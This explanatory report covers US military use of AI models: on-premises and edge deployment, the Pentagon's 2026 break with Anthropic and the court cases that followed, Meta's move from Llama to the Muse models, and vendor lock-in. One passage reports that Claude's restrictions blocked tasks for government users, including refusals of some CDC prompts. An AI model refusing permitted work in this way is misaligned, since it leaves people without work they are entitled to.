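Google now offers a closed model for classified work. Shirodkar (2025), in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, announced that Gemini would run on Google Distributed Cloud, a system that customers can install in their own buildings. One version is air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks, and Shirodkar said it was authorized for secret and top secret US government missions. He wrote that organizations that had to keep data on their premises could previously use only open-source models. If so, Llama's advantage there did not last long. The air-gapped version of Gemini became generally available in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed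 Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, last reviewed in April 2026, lists Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash among the services covered at Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's level for secret data.

Lockheed Martin could therefore seek a closed model for its own servers today. A headquarters on SIPR could do the same, even if it expected to lose its outside connection, as long as it had room for the hardware. Google's system can be as small as one server, but the Nvidia systems that Shirodkar named for Gemini contain eight large processors and can draw about 14 kilowatts, so a patrol cannot carry one. Google also sells a rugged appliance that works with no connection. TechRadar's *Google Cloud unveils its most rugged and tough deployment to date* describes it as suited to disaster zones and remote research stations,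 but it is unclear whether the appliance can run Gemini.

OpenAI says that it is not deploying models on edge devices under its military contract with the department, because someone could use them there for autonomous lethal weapons. This policy did not stop EdgeRunner from adapting gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had already released, for soldiers' laptops.

The military is also trying setups that fall between a distant cloud and a single laptop. Amazon and Special Operations Command Pacific have planned small computing clusters that would each support a battalion, a few thousand troops, in place of larger ones for whole divisions. In Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* (2026), Joshua Hobgood of Amazon said the plan had assumed a working connection "up to the point of a conflict scenario", with most of the AI running in the cloud. The planners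 later found that smaller models could do more of the AI work near the front. Legion sells Centurion, its own edge system, which combines hardware and software for places with poor or no connections.

Users still need a network connection to reach a nearby server. The Marine Corps is evaluating software from a company called Ditto that links radios, phones and drones into a local network when the cloud is out of reach, according to Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (2026). Such a network doesn't depend on a distant data center, but its links still give off signals that an enemy can detect. CSIS cites Ukraine's strikes on Russian headquarters at Chornobaivka as an example of this danger. A unit that has to turn off its radios to stay hidden can use only the models that run on equipment it carries.

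## Independence from the vendor: what holding the weights does and does not secure

Vendor independence means being able to keep, change or replace a system without depending on one supplier's consent or survival. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Palantir and 21 other organizations, argues that open weights reassure customers that they will not become "locked into a single provider". Several of the signers sell the chips, computers and software that anyone running an open-weight model still has to buy.

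Two events in 2026 tested this argument. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, whose closed model it was using for classified work, and Meta stopped developing Llama.

### The break with Anthropic

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. For many months it was one of the few language models available on classified networks, where the military used it through Maven, a platform from the data company Palantir. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed analyzing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead.

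Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon replied that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command".

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act. The label implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while using the Act implied that it was essential. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk on March 3. Three days later, the department ordered Anthropic's products removed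 within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

In a memo setting out the department's reasons, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad had made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

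Sellers of open-weight models appeal to the same fear, that a supplier will switch off a model in the middle of an operation. But there is no sign that Anthropic could have done this. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), that the company has no backdoor into Claude once a national security system is running it. Anthropic cannot see how the department uses the model and limits that use only by contract. The military was still using Claude in operations in Iran two weeks after the designation.

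A copy of Llama would also have kept running, so the two models differ less on this point than the sales pitch implies. Claude may even have the legal advantage, because Anthropic prohibited two uses, while Llama's public license prohibits all military use and contractors rely on an exception whose terms Meta has not published.

Control over refusals is a more solid advantage. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the agency needed Anthropic's help to fix this. With an open-weight model, the agency could have hired someone else to retrain it.

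### The courts and the migration

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, though she noted that the department was free to choose another vendor. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a broader 2018 law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during military operations.

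Anthropic told the court that it had no remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company still shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A downloaded copy of Llama is fixed in this way. Meta cannot tamper with it, but it doesn't improve unless someone else trains it.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets sabotage and deception, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

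On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

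Meanwhile, the department was replacing Claude. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported in March that it would take more than a month just to start the transition in the Iran operations. On September 10, about a week after the 180 days ran out, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven had switched months earlier. Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Michael is not a neutral judge of the replacement, because he wrote the memo against Anthropic.

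Switching models causes problems that a completion percentage doesn't measure. People who have used one model for months know where it tends to fail. Kahn, a researcher who studies how people come to over-trust machines, told Scientific American that users might keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Users who had built the most elaborate workflows around Claude had the most to lose.

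Holding the weights would have let the department keep a familiar model for as long as it wanted. It would not have prevented Hegseth's order, which came from the department itself. A secretary who can remove a closed model from military systems can presumably remove a downloaded one too.

### What came after Llama

Llama's users faced a different problem in April 2026, when Meta released Muse Spark, a closed model, and stopped developing Llama. Critics had alleged that Llama 4's training data contained benchmark answers, and Meta had since reorganized its AI laboratories. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the change a significant loss for developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama.

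Every copy of Llama that a contractor had downloaded still worked the next day, so the promise of independence held in that narrow sense. But Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and then offered no newer open-weight language model for about 16 months.

Meta then changed course again and, on August 10, 2026, released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta trained them by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, in this case Muse Spark. Muse Spark Open followed on October 15. It has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them, which Meta calls the active parameters, for each token.

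The total and active parameter counts affect hardware differently. A computer has to hold all 816 billion parameters in memory, which would take 1,632 GB at 16 bits each and 408 GB at 4 bits. The number of active parameters mostly determines the speed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running the model on two Apple desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. The 16-bit version would not fit, so the weights must be compressed to about 10 bits each or fewer.

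At 8 bits, each new token requires reading about 42 GB of weights. Each Mac can read 1.2 terabytes per second, so the limit is about 29 tokens per second if the machines take turns, and about twice that if they share the work perfectly. Either speed is fast enough for one reader but slow for a headquarters full of analysts.

Two desktop computers are also far easier to house than the eight-processor systems that Google has named for running Gemini on a customer's premises. A command post or a ship could find room for them, but a patrol could not and would have to use a model the size of Muse Glimmer.

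Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model to date, a comparison that excludes closed models and Chinese ones. Nolan wrote in August that Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Chinese open-weight models were approaching the best American models. But the Pentagon is unlikely to put a Chinese model on its classified networks.

A contractor must switch to a newer open-weight model to benefit from it. Scale built Defense Llama on Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, and Booz Allen's Space Llama uses Llama 3.2, released that September. By the end of 2026, both Llama versions were more than two years old.

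Moving to a new model also takes work, because the additional numbers that low-rank adaptation produces fit only the model they were trained on. To put Defense Llama on a Muse model, Scale would have to repeat its training and testing, though it could reuse its examples of military questions and answers. A contractor can also switch to another company's model, as EdgeRunner did when it moved to one from OpenAI.

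### Whose terms apply

Meta writes the license for each model it releases, and the terms have varied. Besides the military ban, the Llama 3.2 license has a commercial condition that depends on how many monthly users a company had when the model came out. This condition is aimed at large consumer services and would hardly affect an arms maker.

Meta exempts anyone who receives Llama inside a finished product from the commercial condition on user numbers, so that condition would not apply to an Army unit using a contractor's tool. But the exemption does not cover the acceptable use policy, so the unit would still depend on Meta's military exception.

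Muse Glimmer uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that allows commercial use, modification and redistribution and does not exclude any field of activity. This looks simpler than Llama's license, but Baseten's *Meta AI*, a page from a company that hosts Meta's models, also mentions a usage policy. If that policy is binding and resembles Llama's, a contractor could again face a ban on military use, despite the Apache license.

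Muse Spark Open has yet another license, the Muse Model License. Meta says only that it has "limited commercial terms" and lets many developers use the model for free, which implies that some will have to pay or negotiate. The release announcement does not mention military use. Meta's 2024 exception and its 2025 extension to allies were both for Llama, so a contractor would be unwise to assume that either covers Muse.

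Meta's FAQ has an entry for government agencies and their partners who are unsure whether Llama's terms permit what they want to do. Meta relies partly on other people to report violations and provides an email address for this. A foreign army can ignore the terms, as China's researchers did, but an American contractor that wants Meta's newest model has to read a new license with each release and may have to ask permission.

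### Dependence on the contractor

Generous terms from Meta would not be enough to make a military customer independent of its vendor. Scale has offered Defense Llama only inside Donovan. If Scale raised its prices or dropped the product, the customer could download plain Llama, but it would lose Scale's fine-tuning and Donovan's connections to the customer's documents unless its contract provided for them.

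Scale's position in the Pentagon has grown stronger. In September 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $100 million with the department's Chief Digital and AI Office. *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026) announced a fivefold increase in May 2026. The $500 million is the most the department can spend, not what Scale has earned. Dan Tadross of Scale told Bloomberg Government that the department had been "pushing the limits" of the original contract.

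Under the agreement, any part of the department can order any Scale product without a new competition. Prices are lower than a unit would probably get by itself, and the AI office pays a share. These arrangements save months of paperwork, but they also give a unit choosing Scale less reason to find out whether another company could do the job better.

Harris, who heads Scale's defense business, lists the main products:

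- Data Engine, for preparing data and building computer vision models;
- the GenAI Platform, on which government developers can fine-tune, test and run their own models on classified networks;
- Donovan, for analysis and decision support;
- short engineering projects for particular missions.

Harris mentions neither Llama nor Defense Llama. Scale may still offer Defense Llama as part of Donovan, which is on the list, but it evidently did not need Llama's name to sell a much larger agreement. The GenAI Platform could also leave customers more independent than Defense Llama does if they are allowed to take their fine-tuned models elsewhere, but Harris does not say whether they are.

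Scale is not independent of Meta either. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale and hired Scale's cofounder, Alexandr Wang, as its chief AI officer. A customer that buys Defense Llama gets the model from Meta and the fine-tuning and platform from Scale, so a change in Meta's priorities could affect all three.

Maven's history suggests that the platform can be harder to replace than the model. When the Pentagon removed Claude, Palantir put other companies' models into Maven within months, and the military kept using the platform without having to change contractors.

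### The Pentagon's own remedy

Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model", a lesson he said would have applied even without the dispute. He asked what would have happened if that model "hadn't kept up with the frontier". Something like that happened to Llama, and holding the weights did not prevent it.

His remedy was to use several suppliers. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that on May 1, 2026, the department signed agreements for its classified networks with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, the startup Reflection, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, the maker of the model Grok.

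The department has done much the same for unclassified work. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a portal meant for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini. The portal had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the portal on August 31. An official said the department wanted an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock" (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

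Those three models are all closed. If one supplier falls behind or quarrels with the department, users can switch to another, whose model is probably better than any they could download. But they cannot retrain these models themselves or connect them freely to other software. One official complained to Vincent in September that they couldn't build AI agents on GenAI.mil because it had no API, the kind of connection that lets other programs use a model.

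Having several suppliers also helps less if they all want similar limits. Many of the companies that signed in May said their agreements included commitments against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. Anthropic had insisted on limits in the same two areas. The department might still get the terms it wants from each company, especially after the appeals court's ruling, but it would have to keep negotiating.

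Some of the Pentagon's AI agreements involve open-weight models. Its agreement with Nvidia covers the company's open Nemotron models. It also signed an agreement with Reflection, which specializes in open models but had not released any at the time.

Palantir plans to use Nemotron to build custom models for government agencies on networks with no outside connection. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* says agencies will fully own these models, including the weights. That promise goes further than Scale's public offer of Defense Llama, and it would let an agency keep its model if it left Palantir. While the agency stayed, Palantir's software would control which data the model can use, and the model would run on NVIDIA's hardware.

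Meta was not among the companies that signed in May, and the Pentagon found other suppliers of open-weight models. Contractors can still bring Llama into the department through their own products, as they have since 2024.
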